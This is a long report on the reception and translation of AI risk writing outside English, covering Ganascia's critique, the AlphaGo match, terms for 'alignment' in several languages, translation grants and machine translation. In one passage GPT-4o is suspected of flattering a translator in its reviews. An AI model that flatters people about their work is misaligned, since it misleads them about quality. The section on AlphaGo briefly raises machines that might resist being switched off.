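Their readers had met this kind of criticism before, some of it from France. The philosopher Éric Sadin's book against Silicon Valley was available in Spanish as *La silicolonización del mundo* when two Uruguayan writers, Arocena and Sansone (2020), recommended it in the newspaper la diaria. In *¿A usted ya lo han silicolonizado?* ("Have They Silicolonised You Yet?"), they write that Sadin sees in the technology industry the adventurous spirit that took Americans west in the 19th century and let them dig up gold without restraint. Sadin was criticising the data economy, not replying to Bostrom, but his book may have prepared readers to distrust anything from California, including warnings about AI.

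### Ganascia and the myth of the singularity

*Le Mythe de la Singularité* (2017) is by Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a Paris computer scientist who chaired the ethics committee of the CNRS, France's national research organisation. It starts from a 2014 newspaper article in which Stephen Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek warned that creating AI might be the last big event in human history. The book is therefore a direct reply to two of the authors discussed here, although Kurzweil gets much of the criticism.

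One of Ganascia's objections is that Kurzweil's date relies on extrapolation. It assumes that computing power will keep doubling at regular intervals, as it had for decades under Moore's law. Ganascia points out that Moore's law is an observation about an industry and could stop holding at any time, since there are physical limits to how small a transistor can get. He adds that speed alone would not make computers intelligent. This objection seriously weakens Kurzweil's dated prediction, but it matters much less for Bostrom, who gave no date. Progress since 2017 has come from better methods and far more spending as well as better chips.

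Ganascia also distinguishes two meanings of autonomy. A driverless car is autonomous in the engineer's sense because nobody has to operate it, but a person still chooses the destination. Philosophers call someone autonomous if they set their own goals, and Ganascia sees no sign of machines doing that. Nishigaki drew a similar distinction in Japan a year later, and Ganascia's fails to address Russell's warning for the same reason.

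Ganascia's view of the motives behind the warnings is close to Diéguez's. He compares the technology companies to arsonist firefighters who raise the alarm about a fire they are lighting. He also suspects that talk of a distant singularity hides their ambition to take over the functions of states. The comparison to arsonists fits executives who both warn about AI and sell it, but not Russell, a university professor, or Hawking, a physicist, who were not selling it.

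The book travelled. Hayakawa published a Japanese translation in the same year, nine years before it issued Yudkowsky and Soares.

### Seoul, March 2016

Between 9 and 15 March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one in Seoul. Lee was one of the best Go players in the world and a national celebrity. The match made *Superintelligence* timely. In the book, published 20 months earlier, Bostrom had noted how fast Go programs were improving and guessed that they might beat the human champion in about a decade.

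The match also illustrated one of Russell's concerns in a harmless form. DeepMind had trained AlphaGo to maximise its chance of winning, regardless of the margin. When it was ahead, it sometimes played moves that gave away points and looked like mistakes to commentators, who assumed it had the same aims as a human player. Sceptics could also point out that Lee won the fourth game with a move that completely disrupted the program's play, and that a game with fixed rules doesn't show that a machine would resist being switched off.

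Korean readers had little chance to draw these parallels at the time, because Bostrom's book seems to have appeared in Korean only in 2017. There are no sales figures to show whether the match helped the book sell, and it is unclear whether newspapers then paid more attention to Tegmark and Russell.

The official reaction is better known. Two days after the last game, the government announced that it would spend about a trillion won (then some $860 million) on AI over five years. President Park Geun-hye said the country was lucky to have had the "AlphaGo shock" before it was too late, by which she meant too late to catch up. As in Japan a few months earlier, officials worried about falling behind other countries, and their remedy was to build more AI.

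### Suspicion and its limits

Spanish and French critics, including philosophers and a computer scientist as well as columnists, shared a distrust of the technology companies. There is no comparable Korean evidence. A government's spending plan provides little evidence of what readers thought, so it does not justify concluding that Koreans trusted the companies more.

Ganascia and Diéguez differ in what could prove them wrong. Ganascia makes claims about what machines can do, so each advance in AI makes his case harder to defend. Diéguez objects mainly to the power of the people who own the systems, and his objection gets stronger as the systems improve because those people then control more. That may be why the 2026 articles are mostly about executives and hardly mention Moore's law. Yudkowsky and Soares also have more difficulty answering this kind of criticism with evidence of progress,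 since a critic can accept all of it and still ask who benefits from the fear.

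## What happens to the key terms, and how good are the translations?

The vocabulary of AI risk was strange even to English readers when it was new. Translators can keep the English word, which means very little to a newcomer, or coin a term from native roots, which brings unwanted associations. The table lists common translations with their literal meanings. Most of them have alternatives that are also in use.

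| English | Chinese | Japanese | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alignment | 对齐 (lining up) | アラインメント (the English sound) | Alignment | согласование (coordination); выравнивание (levelling) |
| superintelligence | 超级智能 (super intelligence) | 超知能 (super intelligence); スーパーインテリジェンス (the English sound) | Superintelligenz | сверхразум (super-mind); суперинтеллект (super-intellect) |
| existential risk | 生存危机 (survival crisis); 生存风险 (survival risk) | 存亡リスク (risk of survival or ruin) | existenzielles Risiko | экзистенциальный риск (existential risk) |
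| longtermism | 长期主义 (long-term-ism) | 長期主義 (long-term-ism) | Longtermism | лонгтермизм (the English sound) |
| effective altruism | 有效利他主义 (effective benefiting-others-ism) | 効果的利他主義 (the same) | effektiver Altruismus | эффективный альтруизм (effective altruism) |

"Alignment" is the hardest term to translate. Chinese writers use the word for lining up text against a margin, which staff at Chinese technology companies also use for getting colleagues to agree on a plan. Both senses suit the alignment problem well. Japanese writers usually write the English word phonetically, so readers have to learn its meaning.

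Russian has two candidate translations of "alignment". Russian Wikipedia uses согласование, which suggests coordination or getting a document approved. In *Translating everything with LLMs*, Claude Sonnet 4's translation of a long essay used выравнивание, which is closer to levelling a floor. It is hard to picture what levelling a machine would mean, but a machine that seeks approval is at least near to what Russell proposes.

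Polish members of effective altruism (EA) argued at length about how to translate "alignment" and settled on *dostosowywanie*, which means making something suitable for a purpose. A government document used *wychowywanie*, the word for bringing up a child. The two words suggest different solutions. Someone who first meets alignment as upbringing will expect patience and a good example to work, but Yudkowsky and Soares think no such approach would. The Indonesian, Russian and Arabic Wikipedia articles had titles closer to "the AI control problem", an older name for the subject. This also changes the meaning, since people can be controlled, as in a prison, without changing what they want.

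The words for superintelligence differ less. The Russian сверхразум contains the word for "mind" or "reason", so it may encourage the common mistake of thinking that the danger depends on a machine becoming conscious. The Chinese word suggests this less, because 智能 is also the "smart" in "smartphone", but it can make a superintelligence sound like a routine product upgrade.

The adjective in "existential risk" is hard to translate. In German, *existenziell* often describes a threat to someone's livelihood, and the Russian adjective makes educated readers think of Sartre. The Russian title of Bostrom's essay, "Threats to the Existence of Humanity", is much clearer, though it covers extinction but not permanent ruin.

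Wordplay is even harder to translate. *Keep the Future Human*, the essay that Claude translated, redefines AGI as high autonomy, generality and intelligence. This works in French, where the three nouns start with the same letters. In Polish the initials are A-O-I, and a Polish reader found it weird that the translation had no link back to the English acronym.

### Two Chinese phrases

The first Chinese name for effective altruism, 有效利他主义, was a direct translation. In *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages* (2018), Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, who had lived in China for almost a year, objected that the word for altruism implied great self-sacrifice. The name also sounded obviously foreign, and like a political ideology that the government might not welcome.

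The last two characters, 主义, probably explain much of the term's political connotations. They mean "doctrine" and also end the Chinese words for socialism and Marxism, whereas English speakers hardly notice the "-ism" in "altruism". The hint of self-sacrifice is also misleading, because a reader who expects sacrifice will judge members by how much they give up, while the movement cares about how much good the gift does.

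Chinese investors and executives already use 长期主义, the word for longtermism, to praise patience over quick profits, so a reader new to longtermism may expect advice on long-term investing.

Todd's other example was 生存危机, one possible translation of "existential risk". It differs by one character from 生化危机, the Chinese title of *Resident Evil*, a computer game in which a company's virus turns people into zombies. The resemblance is unfortunate for a movement that wants people to take engineered pandemics seriously. 危机 also means "crisis" rather than "risk", which suggests that the disaster has already begun. Replacing it with 风险, the ordinary word for risk, solves both problems, so this case is better evidence that translators need to know popular culture than that the idea is hard to translate.

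Todd said the difficulty goes beyond names, because Chinese writing uses historical analogies and ancient quotations far more than English does. He suggested quoting Mozi, who wrote around 400 BC about universal concern (兼愛) for all people, instead of the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. This would make the ideas sound less foreign, but it would also bring in whatever else Chinese readers associate with Mozi. German translators had the same problem with German philosophers.

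### A German word for longtermism

In 2022 Konstantin Pilz, who organised the German translation project described earlier, offered €50 for the best German translation of "longtermism". Another member of the community offered up to €200 more for especially promising ideas. Replies to the announcement, *Contest*, ranged from the plain *Langfristdenken* (long-term thinking) to *Giga-Generationen-Vertrag*, a joking reference to the German pension system's "contract between generations". One person's grandmother favoured *Langfristigkeit*, roughly "long-termness".

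One participant pointed out that German philosophers had been publishing on *Zukunftsethik* (the ethics of the future) for decades. They included Hans Jonas and Dieter Birnbacher. Birnbacher worked out a utilitarian version in 1988 and introduced the term *Langzeitverantwortung* (long-term responsibility). Others objected that these words belonged to particular theories, and that Birnbacher's term might lead people to think longtermism is simply utilitarianism. Another participant said that everyone in Germany already uses the word *Nachhaltigkeit* (sustainability). That is true of everyday German, but the word would make readers think of forests and recycling rather than AI.

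Pilz tested the best suggestions on the public in *Germans' opinions on translations of "longtermism"* (Pilz, 2022). Thirty-five people in Germany answered for €2 each on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and Pilz excluded three careless answers. The other 32 people rated each word from 1 to 6 in two sentences, one about longtermism and one about a woman who held that view and wanted more money spent on preventing pandemics.

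| | The view | The person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Zukunftsschutz* (future protection) | 4.4 | 4.6 | 9.0 |
| *Longtermism* | 4.0 | 3.9 | 7.9 |

*Zukunftsschutz* won, and the person who first proposed it got the €50. But the survey's sentence about the view defined it as giving higher priority to the *Schutz* (protection) of future generations, which strongly hinted at the winning word. When a commenter pointed this out, Pilz admitted to having favoured the word and perhaps having had it in mind when writing the survey.

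The 32 respondents' average answer was 3.97, which is on the side of keeping the English name but too close to the neutral 3.5 to show a preference either way. The standard deviation was 1.49, giving a standard error of about 0.26, so the average is less than two standard errors from neutral.

One good objection to *Zukunftsschutz* was that it names an activity, while longtermism is a moral view, and a person can hold the view without doing the activity or vice versa. The word also resembles *Klimaschutz* (climate protection), and quite a few respondents had already mistaken the idea for environmentalism. The resemblance could attract readers who expect texts about the environment and find something else.

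Pilz kept the English word in the end because *Die Zeit* and *Der Spiegel* had used it before the contest began. Anyone who searched for it after reading a critical article would then also find the translations.

### New titles

Publishers can change a title more freely than translators can change a text. The Russian edition of *Superintelligence* is called *Искусственный интеллект. Этапы. Угрозы. Стратегии* ("Artificial Intelligence. Stages. Threats. Strategies"). The last three words follow the English subtitle, "Paths, Dangers, Strategies", fairly closely, but the main title replaces "superintelligence" with "artificial intelligence". That probably helps in bookshops, where more people look for books on AI, but it hides the book's subject. Bostrom warns about machines far more capable than those available at the time. "Stages" is also misleading, because stages follow one another and Bostrom's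 paths are alternatives, such as programming an AI or copying a brain.

The Russian and Chinese editions of Russell's *Human Compatible* both changed how the title presents control. The English subtitle is "Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control". The Russian title, *Совместимость. Как контролировать искусственный интеллект* ("Compatibility. How to Control Artificial Intelligence"), makes the book sound like a set of instructions. The Chinese title, *AI新生：破解人机共存密码* (roughly "AI's New Life: Cracking the Code of Human–Machine Coexistence"), replaces control with coexistence. That suggests two parties with interests of their own, while Russell wants machines whose only aim is to satisfy human interests.

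The key word in the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is "anyone", which covers careful laboratories as well as reckless ones. The Spanish and Dutch titles keep it. Hayakawa's Japanese title has no subject, which is normal in Japanese, so readers can supply "we" or "the Americans". But it replaces "it" with superintelligent AI, so Japanese readers can see from the cover what must not be built.

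### Who makes fewer mistakes?

No one has systematically checked the translations already online. In 2022, Eli Rose of Open Philanthropy set up a spreadsheet to help translators coordinate, and warned in it that many of the listed translations had not been checked for quality and that some might be worth redoing. The existing tests compare translators, and all are small.

Open Philanthropy ran the most careful comparison of translators, a pilot described in *Open Phil is seeking bilingual people to help translate web content*. Guille Costa, an intern, supervised a few professional translators and a few bilingual members of the effective altruism community as they translated texts into Portuguese. Costa then judged the translations without knowing who had produced each one. On average, the best translations from the two groups were about equally good.

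Rose admitted that a small sample and a single judge provide little evidence. Comparing only the best work also favours the group whose quality varies more. If one of ten amateurs is gifted and the other nine are bad, the amateurs can still match ten competent professionals by this measure. But a funder that gives everyone a trial task and keeps the good translators, as Open Philanthropy planned to, mostly needs to know how good the best ones are.

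A commenter was unconvinced and wanted Open Philanthropy to ask for trained translators, since speaking two languages does not make someone a translator. Another added that people should translate only into their native language. Rose replied that judging a translation is a different skill from producing one, and gave the example of recognising a bad English translation from French without knowing any French. Rose also thought the translations had to convey the ideas accurately but did not need to meet a literary standard.

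The Russian team's experience counts against Rose's example. A reader who knows no French can notice a clumsy English sentence but cannot tell when a smooth one is mistranslated. The team says most readers miss such errors because they don't stop to work out exactly what they have read. The mistranslated atomic bomb sentence that shocked Rosengrün also read smoothly. A reviewer therefore has to compare the two texts line by line, which takes far longer than reading the translation.

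In 2022, before ChatGPT, the same team found that Google Translate made fewer mistakes than 80% of the people who sent in a test translation. The best Russian professionals were unavailable because of long commitments to big publishing houses, so the result is weaker evidence for machine translation than it seems. The team did not report how many people applied or how it counted mistakes. It looked for people who think about what they read, and the two translators it hired came from the EA and LessWrong community. This fits poorly with the Portuguese finding that membership in the community made no difference. Perhaps good professionals were easier to hire in Portuguese.

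In Pilz's German comparison, a translator working with a machine clearly did better than the machine alone. This is compatible with the Russian result, despite the apparent contradiction. Pilz's translator was already doing the job, while the Russian team was testing everyone who applied, and a text can contain few mistakes and still read badly. Pilz's test was not blind, because he could easily tell the two German versions apart, and it involved one translator and one judge. The practical benefit was a shorter proofreading stage.

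### Machine translation since 2025

By 2025 the case for automatically translating everything was strong enough that *Why haven't we auto-translated all AI alignment content?* asked whether there was any reason not to. It describes Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a pretty good translator. By default the model was too literal and left perhaps one word in a thousand untranslated, but better instructions mostly fixed this.

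The translations in the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4 were also literal, and the Polish one had a worse problem. The essay calls for humanity to close the gates *to* AGI, but the Polish version had them closing "before AGI" in one place and "for AGI" in another. A Polish friend noticed this, though many readers miss this kind of error. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, reviewed all the translations. It always suggested changes but said the translations were mostly fine, which the experimenter suspected was flattery. Newer models may not make the same mistakes.

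Some languages also cost more than others, because companies charge for language models by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. The essay's first chapter took 1,051 tokens in English, 1,541 in Mandarin, 1,730 in German, about 1,870 in Russian and Japanese, and 3,309 in Greek. The experiment was so cheap that the extra cost hardly matters, but the experimenter worried that a language needing many tokens probably made up little of the model's training data, and that quality might suffer.

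A larger evaluation, *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?* (May 2026), tested 15 models on 22 language pairs. Pairs without English consistently scored lower on COMET, an automatic measure meant to predict how people would rate a translation. This hardly affects AI risk writing that starts in English, as most of it does, but it matters more for replies in other languages. A Korean reader would probably get a poorer translation of Mühlhoff's German or Nishigaki's Japanese than of Bostrom's English. Machine translation may therefore spread the English arguments faster than it lets their critics in other languages read one another. An average score also cannot show whether a model has mistranslated a key term, for example by rendering "alignment" as "levelling".

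A translation of a technical paper has to keep the layout intact as well as get the wording right. In *Science Across Languages*, Kleidermacher and Zou (2026) used language models to translate published articles while preserving the file format that journals use. They designed the method for journals, and a publisher of alignment research could use it too.

Translation projects have mostly kept people involved. MIRI, for example, turned down offers to translate its supplement using only a language model. By February 2026, Tlön was preparing the appendices of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in Italian, Russian and Spanish, and *AI 2027* in Spanish, French and Italian. It had already published collections of EA texts in five languages, including Japanese and Korean. Tlön's home page does not mention whether models write its first drafts, but the organisation does use synthetic voices to read most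 of the articles on its Spanish site aloud. It chose a voice service about ten times as expensive as the next best one, partly because the cheaper one mispronounced some Spanish words.

Smaller projects are more open about their methods. *Democratising access to the world's best ideas*, a one-person site from 2026, offers human-reviewed GPT-5.2 translations of Matt Shumer's essay on AI progress, *Something Big Is Happening*.

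In February 2026, gewind (2026) proposed in *gewind's Quick takes* that the EA Forum translate its content automatically and by default. The idea came from Reddit, whose machine-translated pages had begun to appear whenever gewind searched Google in German. A translation button, which someone had suggested two years earlier, helps only people who are already on the page, whereas a translated page can appear in the search results of an official or donor who would never search in English.

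With that many pages, nobody could review each one, and a bad word for a key term would appear on all of them. The experimenter who used Claude recommended compiling one glossary for every project to share. Somebody would first have to settle the arguments about each word, as the Poles did for "alignment". The model also might not follow the glossary. Claude listed the Polish community's word as a second choice in its own glossary, but never used it in the translation.

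## Was it wise to translate, and who paid for it?

In March 2018, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours argued that the effective altruism (EA) movement should delay translating its writings. In August 2022, Open Philanthropy called for translators and funded their work. Most of the evidence isn't about AI risk alone, because Todd was writing about EA in general and Open Philanthropy's programme also covered EA and rationality.

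### Todd's case for waiting

Todd had spent a year studying how effective altruism might spread in China. In *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages*, he argued that most translation should wait, and should wait longer for more foreign cultures.

His main reason was lock-in. Once a message is public, websites and articles keep repeating it, and people seldom revise a first impression. 80,000 Hours was once known for recommending "earning to give", taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. It had since said many times that this is usually not the best option, but many people still thought earning to give was its main advice. If such mistakes are this hard to undo, it is worth waiting to get the message right.

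Todd also thought the ideas were very hard to translate, and not only because of the Chinese terms. English texts often recommend charities in Africa, which is little use in a country where people rarely give abroad and foreign non-profits are not allowed to raise money. A good translator must write very well in the new language and know the movement thoroughly, and few people could do both. He guessed that French was fairly safe and that Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Arabic should wait longest.

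The English texts were also out of date. *Doing Good Better*, William MacAskill's 2015 introduction to the movement, is largely about donations and global health. By 2018 Todd thought careers and policy often mattered more than donations, and global catastrophes were more urgent than health. A translation would have given new readers a view that he and his colleagues no longer held.

Finally, he considered publicity a poor way to win committed people. Someone who gives 20% of their income instead of 2%, and chooses ten times as well where to give it, does 100 times as much good, so one committed person is worth a hundred who are vaguely interested. The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't favour conversation over text. An essay with thousands of readers needs to produce only a handful of committed people to beat a year of conversations.

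Todd wanted people to build a local movement first. They would start with friends and existing members who spoke the language, then hold small talks for promising groups. Once they had about 100 members, they could begin to write and try out drafts on people they knew, but they would publish only after a lot of testing. He asked what MacAskill would have written if he had been Chinese.

One objection is that hardly anyone will join a movement they can't read about. Todd answered with a survey in which personal referral was the most common way people joined, and the media played a small part. But most of the respondents could presumably read English, so a friend could always send them a link after a conversation.

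### The replies

David Moss, a researcher who surveys the EA community, replied to *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages* that most of its argument applied to media campaigns abroad, not to translation. He argued that an outdated book was a reason to translate a newer one, or to write one soon. He also saw the difficulty of Chinese as little evidence about French or German, and thought most active groups outside the English-speaking world were closer to those cases. On accuracy, he argued that if even a translation of *Doing Good Better* strays too far from the movement's views, a text that newcomers write from scratch may stray further.

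Todd answered that in practice people don't translate a text and then keep it to themselves. Moss knew several organisers who wanted to do nearly that, by handing out translations at meetings, and he wasn't sure how far a group could grow without texts in its own language. He also doubted that lock-in affects individuals as it does the public. A newspaper reader may keep an old idea of the movement for years, but a member who has read an outdated book can learn at the next meeting that opinion has changed. Another commenter had several times explained to new readers of *Doing Good Better* that opinion had changed.

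The best evidence for Todd's argument came from the Effective Altruism Foundation, which had built the movement in Germany and Switzerland. One of its staff wrote that it had made several avoidable mistakes early on and that two misunderstandings were very hard to correct. People thought the movement was only about donating to the charities recommended by GiveWell, an American charity evaluator. They also saw it as Peter Singer's philosophy put into practice, and many articles quoted his views on infanticide. Members tried to explain newer ideas in interviews, but journalists kept asking about donations.

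The misunderstandings persisted, but it is less clear that translation caused them. Singer had been notorious in Germany since 1989, when protesters disrupted his lectures, so journalists could have found those views without any help from translators. The staff member also named as a likely cause the fact that Singer's and MacAskill's books were available in German while much of the more advanced material was not. The complaint seems to be that translation stopped after the introductory books. More translation might have helped, but it would have had to be kept up to date, which the staff member considered even harder than getting the quality right.

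A Chinese reader living in the West broadly agreed with Todd but saw a danger in his alternative. Missionaries the reader knew roughly ten years earlier said the police closely watched their activities with local people and sometimes harassed them. A foreign movement that recruits in person may therefore attract more attention than a translated article.

Waiting also has disadvantages. An organiser of the Czech EA group wrote that its core members could have gone into research, finance or politics, and that some might have lost interest if they had waited longer. The organiser suggested starting in small countries, where a mistake does limited damage. Someone else proposed testing publicity in Taiwan before trying it in China, although a bad Chinese text published in Taiwan could easily reach readers on the mainland.

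Todd's argument also assumes that people will form no impression of a movement that stays quiet, but the Portuguese-language volunteers found that they do. According to *Translations*, one of the top search results in Portuguese was for some time an attack on "defective altruism" by the head of Charity Navigator, an American charity-rating organisation. In 2022 a prominent video still described effective altruism as an NGO that follows Singer's ideas and uses artificial intelligence to find the best donation. German newspapers had also called longtermism dangerous before anyone in the movement explained it in German. Silence would protect first impressions of AI risk even less, since people in most countries first encountered the idea in *The Terminator*.

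In January 2022 Todd softened his advice. He stood by it for China, Russia and the Arabic-speaking countries, but thought he might have been too negative about smaller countries with closer cultures. He wished he had stressed that reaching new languages was very important, and he recommended finding a capable team of native speakers and then investing heavily in them. Open Philanthropy asked for something similar after first trying a different approach.

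### The miniature author

Eli Rose and Jennifer Waldmann of Open Philanthropy published *Open Phil is seeking bilingual people to help translate web content* seven months after Todd's comment. They agreed with him that politics made some languages risky and that translations had to be good and worked best alongside people working locally, but they did not accept these as reasons to keep waiting. Most languages, such as French, Spanish and Japanese, seemed substantially less risky to them. Todd would have left Japanese until last, along with three other languages.

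The case for paying translators rested on the comparison mentioned earlier, in which a translator is a "miniature copy of the author" and gets a fraction of Nate Soares's effect for less effort than he put in. *Open Phil is seeking bilingual people to help translate web content* also lists serious omissions in this comparison. Soares wrote *On Caring* for a community that already read and shared his essays, while a translator into French may start with no audience. Readers of a translation may also struggle to act on it, because the movement's jobs and events are hard to reach for people who don't speak English. But these readers were less likely to come across the idea without the translation, so the translator deserves more of the credit for what they go on to do.

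The people who can most easily take a job at an English-speaking organisation could have read the essay in English, so a translation reaches fewer potential recruits than the comparison suggests. They include teenagers whose English is still improving, and people who read English well but spend their time online in another language. One Brazilian translator observed that many Brazilians who could read Yuval Noah Harari in English first heard of him when a translation came out.

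For AI risk, however, the most important readers may be people who never need such a job. A Japanese official or a Korean chip engineer can affect what happens without leaving home. *Translating everything with LLMs* chose languages roughly on this basis, looking at which countries mattered to the supply of chips, sat on the UN Security Council or spent heavily on defence. *Why haven't we auto-translated all AI alignment content?* argued similarly that Lithuanians would probably like to know that AI might kill them, but can't put pressure on the politicians who could slow the race. Open Philanthropy was willing to consider most languages with more than five million speakers, which is a reasonable test for finding future researchers but a crude one for finding people with influence over AI.

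### Where the money went

By November 2023 Open Philanthropy had made about 40 grants totalling some $950,000, or roughly $24,000 each. Most went to people working part-time on a single language, whom it paid for their time rather than by the word. It had raised the minimum commitment from five hours a week to 20 that March, and said it especially wanted applicants for Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese because it had received few. It then ended the part-time grants. It said its team had too little capacity, and announced no finding about whether the translations had worked.

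Open Philanthropy's page on translation projects gave a total of $1,545,047 in March 2024. That is almost $600,000 more than the figure from four months earlier, so it probably includes grants to groups that the earlier count left out. By April 2025 Open Philanthropy had raised the total to about $1,766,000. The recipients were EA groups in France, Norway, Germany, Japan and Vietnam, a company that translated into Portuguese, and individuals working in 13 languages. Together they covered every language listed in the 2022 call except Polish, and added Norwegian, Serbian and Hindi. Norwegian is a surprising choice, since Norwegians read English about as well as anyone in Europe.

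Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, lists another $653,072 for Tlön to translate and distribute texts on AI safety, global catastrophic risks and effective altruism. The translation page doesn't name Tlön, so this grant is probably separate from the funding listed there, which would bring the total to about $2.4 million. The grant is also the clearest case of the new model, in which one organisation hires the translators and looks after the translations.

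Although the 2022 call left out books, Open Philanthropy gave the German charity Effektiv Spenden €26,000 for a translation of Singer's *The Life You Can Save*, which the charity would distribute free as an e-book and audiobook. The choice makes sense for a charity that raises donations, but it must have strengthened the impression of the movement that the Effective Altruism Foundation had struggled to correct.

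| What Open Philanthropy paid for | Amount |
|---|---|
| About 40 mostly part-time grants, to November 2023 | about $950,000 |
| Everything on its translation page, to April 2025 | about $1,766,000 |
| Tlön | $653,072 |
| German edition of *The Life You Can Save* | $25,458 |
| Kurzgesagt, new videos and translations of old ones | $2,649,936 |

The largest sum went to Kurzgesagt, a studio whose YouTube channel already had an audience. Open Philanthropy's *Kurzgesagt* describes a two-year contract for videos on effective altruism and humanity's long-term future. The studio also intended to use the money to translate existing videos, but it isn't known how much went on that. The whole contract is worth more than all the text grants put together, and it avoids the main weakness of the miniature author, which is the lack of an existing audience.

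### What the grantees reported

Open Philanthropy was probably right to reject an experiment that would have delayed translation into some randomly chosen languages. With so few languages, an event such as Russia's war would have hidden all but the largest effects. Open Philanthropy also expected to learn enough from what it knew about each project. But an experiment could randomize articles instead of languages. A grantee with 16 finished articles could promote eight of them, chosen at random, and compare the traffic. A course could also ask applicants which language they first read about AI risk in. No results of this kind have been found.

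*Translations in Brazil* is the frankest of the grantees' own accounts. It is by a philosopher who signs as Ramiro and received a grant in August 2022. Ramiro's first aim was to supply texts for an online course at the Federal University of Uberlândia. The course did not require students to read English, and its programme relied on a handbook from 2015. Ramiro hired translators and a search-engine specialist and published about 56,100 words, more than a third of them in a glossary. The course got its texts, but they attracted less attention than Ramiro had hoped.

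Ramiro concluded that buying advertisements probably does more for traffic than adding new texts, unless a translation supports a larger effort to build a community. Most potential recruits could already read English well enough, apart from some school pupils. Getting a good book translated and reviewed in major newspapers might work better, though Ramiro put the chance of that at slightly under 50%. By the end, Ramiro wasn't sure that translating web texts, or paying others to do it, was still worth the time.

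The report also contains a little support for Todd. When a translator asked permission to use a text from the movement's own handbook, the organisation that first published the text replied that its views had changed and that it didn't recommend a translation. Permissions became much easier once the EA Forum put new posts under a licence that lets anyone translate them.

The Portuguese-language volunteers, who had published almost 400 posts, were an obvious choice for a grant. Open Philanthropy approached them, but they unanimously decided that they didn't need the money and wanted to remain volunteers. They valued their seven years of translations at about $64,000 at commercial rates. At those rates, the $950,000 would have paid for nearly 15 such collections. Nobody has published a word count for the 40 grants, so we can't compare what they produced with that figure.

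The only report on a translated AI safety course also comes from Brazil. Luan Rafael translated BlueDot Impact's governance course into Portuguese, took on its alignment course as well, and withdrew $3,000 from Manifund, a site where donors back individual projects. According to a progress report on Manifund, a planned online programme in Portuguese had not started. One university study group seemed inactive and another was unsure how to continue, though a third was becoming active again and wanted the material. The text was ready before there was anyone to teach it, the order Todd had warned against. The mistake cost only $3,000, and the material was available when the third group asked for it.

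Rafael had better luck with texts that already had readers. The Future of Life Institute linked to his Portuguese version of its 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, and Bostrom put the translation of his *Letter from Utopia* on his website. Readers of the originals can therefore find the translations, and neither the institute nor Bostrom had to pay for advertising.

In France the grant paid for professional translation and a way to avoid duplication. *EA content in French* reports that EA France commissioned translations of 16 articles, about 67,000 words. It also kept a shared glossary and a spreadsheet of who was translating what, which at least two other projects used. Ten candidates had translated the same 500 words, and three team members picked the best two without knowing who they were. One of the two, an agency, then delivered substandard work that took a long time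 to edit. A short test is evidently a limited guide to later work, and Open Philanthropy had recommended trial tasks to all its grantees. The announcement was published too early to report on readers.

A Slovak programmer spent more than a year translating all of *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* without pay and put it online for free. The translation had no visible effect. Friends had warned that anyone serious about rationality would already be reading it in English, but the translator had hoped to reach exceptions, such as very young people or those who are bad at languages. The translator estimated that about five people in Slovakia were interested, and all of them had read the original. The translator advised a Romanian who was considering a similar project not to do it unless they enjoyed translating for its own sake.

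Someone replied that the Russian translations seemed to have had a reasonable effect, so perhaps a language needs a minimum number of potentially interested people before translation is useful. Slovak has about five million speakers, right at Open Philanthropy's cut-off. But audience size can't be the whole explanation, because Portuguese has far more speakers than Russian and Ramiro was disappointed too. Moscow also had regular meetings where people who liked the texts could talk to others who had read them, so the Russian example fits Todd's advice to find people first at least as well as it fits the argument for translating.

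### After the part-time grants

Tlön has become the main test of whether a full-time organisation does better than part-time grantees. Stafforini announced its Spanish site in March 2025, with more than 650,000 words of translations, nearly ten times the French project's total. Tlön planned to add two to four articles a month and to have translations of recent pieces ready within a week of the English originals, which would largely resolve Todd's complaint about outdated texts. It has not published figures on what readers did after reading the translations.

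Open Philanthropy's later plans hardly mention translation. Its August 2024 call, *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, invites proposals for courses, events, groups, books, films and podcasts. A translator could still apply, since the call welcomes projects that bring well-covered subjects to new audiences. But Open Philanthropy no longer has a separate translation programme and has not published an evaluation of the one that ended.

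Some of the need for grants has also gone. The experiment with Claude cost about $45 for 17 languages, compared with an average grant of about $24,000, but it left most of the checking undone. In the discussion of whether to translate everything automatically, one user worried that machine translation would garble the subtle warnings that even native English speakers tend to overlook, such as why an obvious fix for alignment won't work. That is a good reason to spend money on reviewers instead of first drafts. Cheap machine translation also makes Todd's advice much harder to follow, because a movement can delay its first impression in a language only if everyone who speaks that language agrees to wait.

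## Which writings stayed in English, and why?

Machine translation is now so cheap that cost alone can't explain why most AI risk writing has stayed in English. The kind of text matters more. Publishers have issued or planned Yudkowsky and Soares's book in at least ten languages, but the best-known beginners' course on AI safety has a documented translation into only one.

| Kind of text | Who usually supplies the translation | How much of it | Documented languages |
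|---|---|---|---|
| Trade books | foreign publishers | whole books | at least ten for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
| Introductory essays | volunteers, grantees, sympathetic websites | hundreds of essays in a few languages, a handful in others | Portuguese, Spanish, Russian, French, German and others |
| Courses | one grantee | one course and at least part of another | Portuguese |
| Long forum arguments | volunteers | all or part of the Sequences | Slovak, Russian |
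| Technical papers and surveys | volunteers and local organisations | a few texts | Russian, Chinese |
| *AI 2027* | bloggers, journalists, language models | mostly summaries | Chinese, Japanese |
| International AI Safety Report | the British government | the executive summary | Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian, Spanish |

The last column covers only translations that someone has described publicly, so it leaves out any that fans made but never reported.

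Introductory essays reach other languages by the most varied routes. Lampadia, a Peruvian opinion site, translated and published "The Road to Superintelligence", an essay from the popular American blog Wait But Why, telling readers that superintelligence would permanently alter our understanding of what it means to be human and that anyone in the technology industry should think about the dangers. This took only an editor who liked the essay, with no need for a grant or ties to a movement. Most long forum arguments and nearly all technical papers can't spread this way because newcomers can't follow them on their own.

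Translated works can keep some English too. *Translating everything with LLMs* describes an attempt to translate a diagram into Dutch. One model misplaced labels and another made spelling mistakes, so all the diagrams were left in English.

### The priority list of 2022

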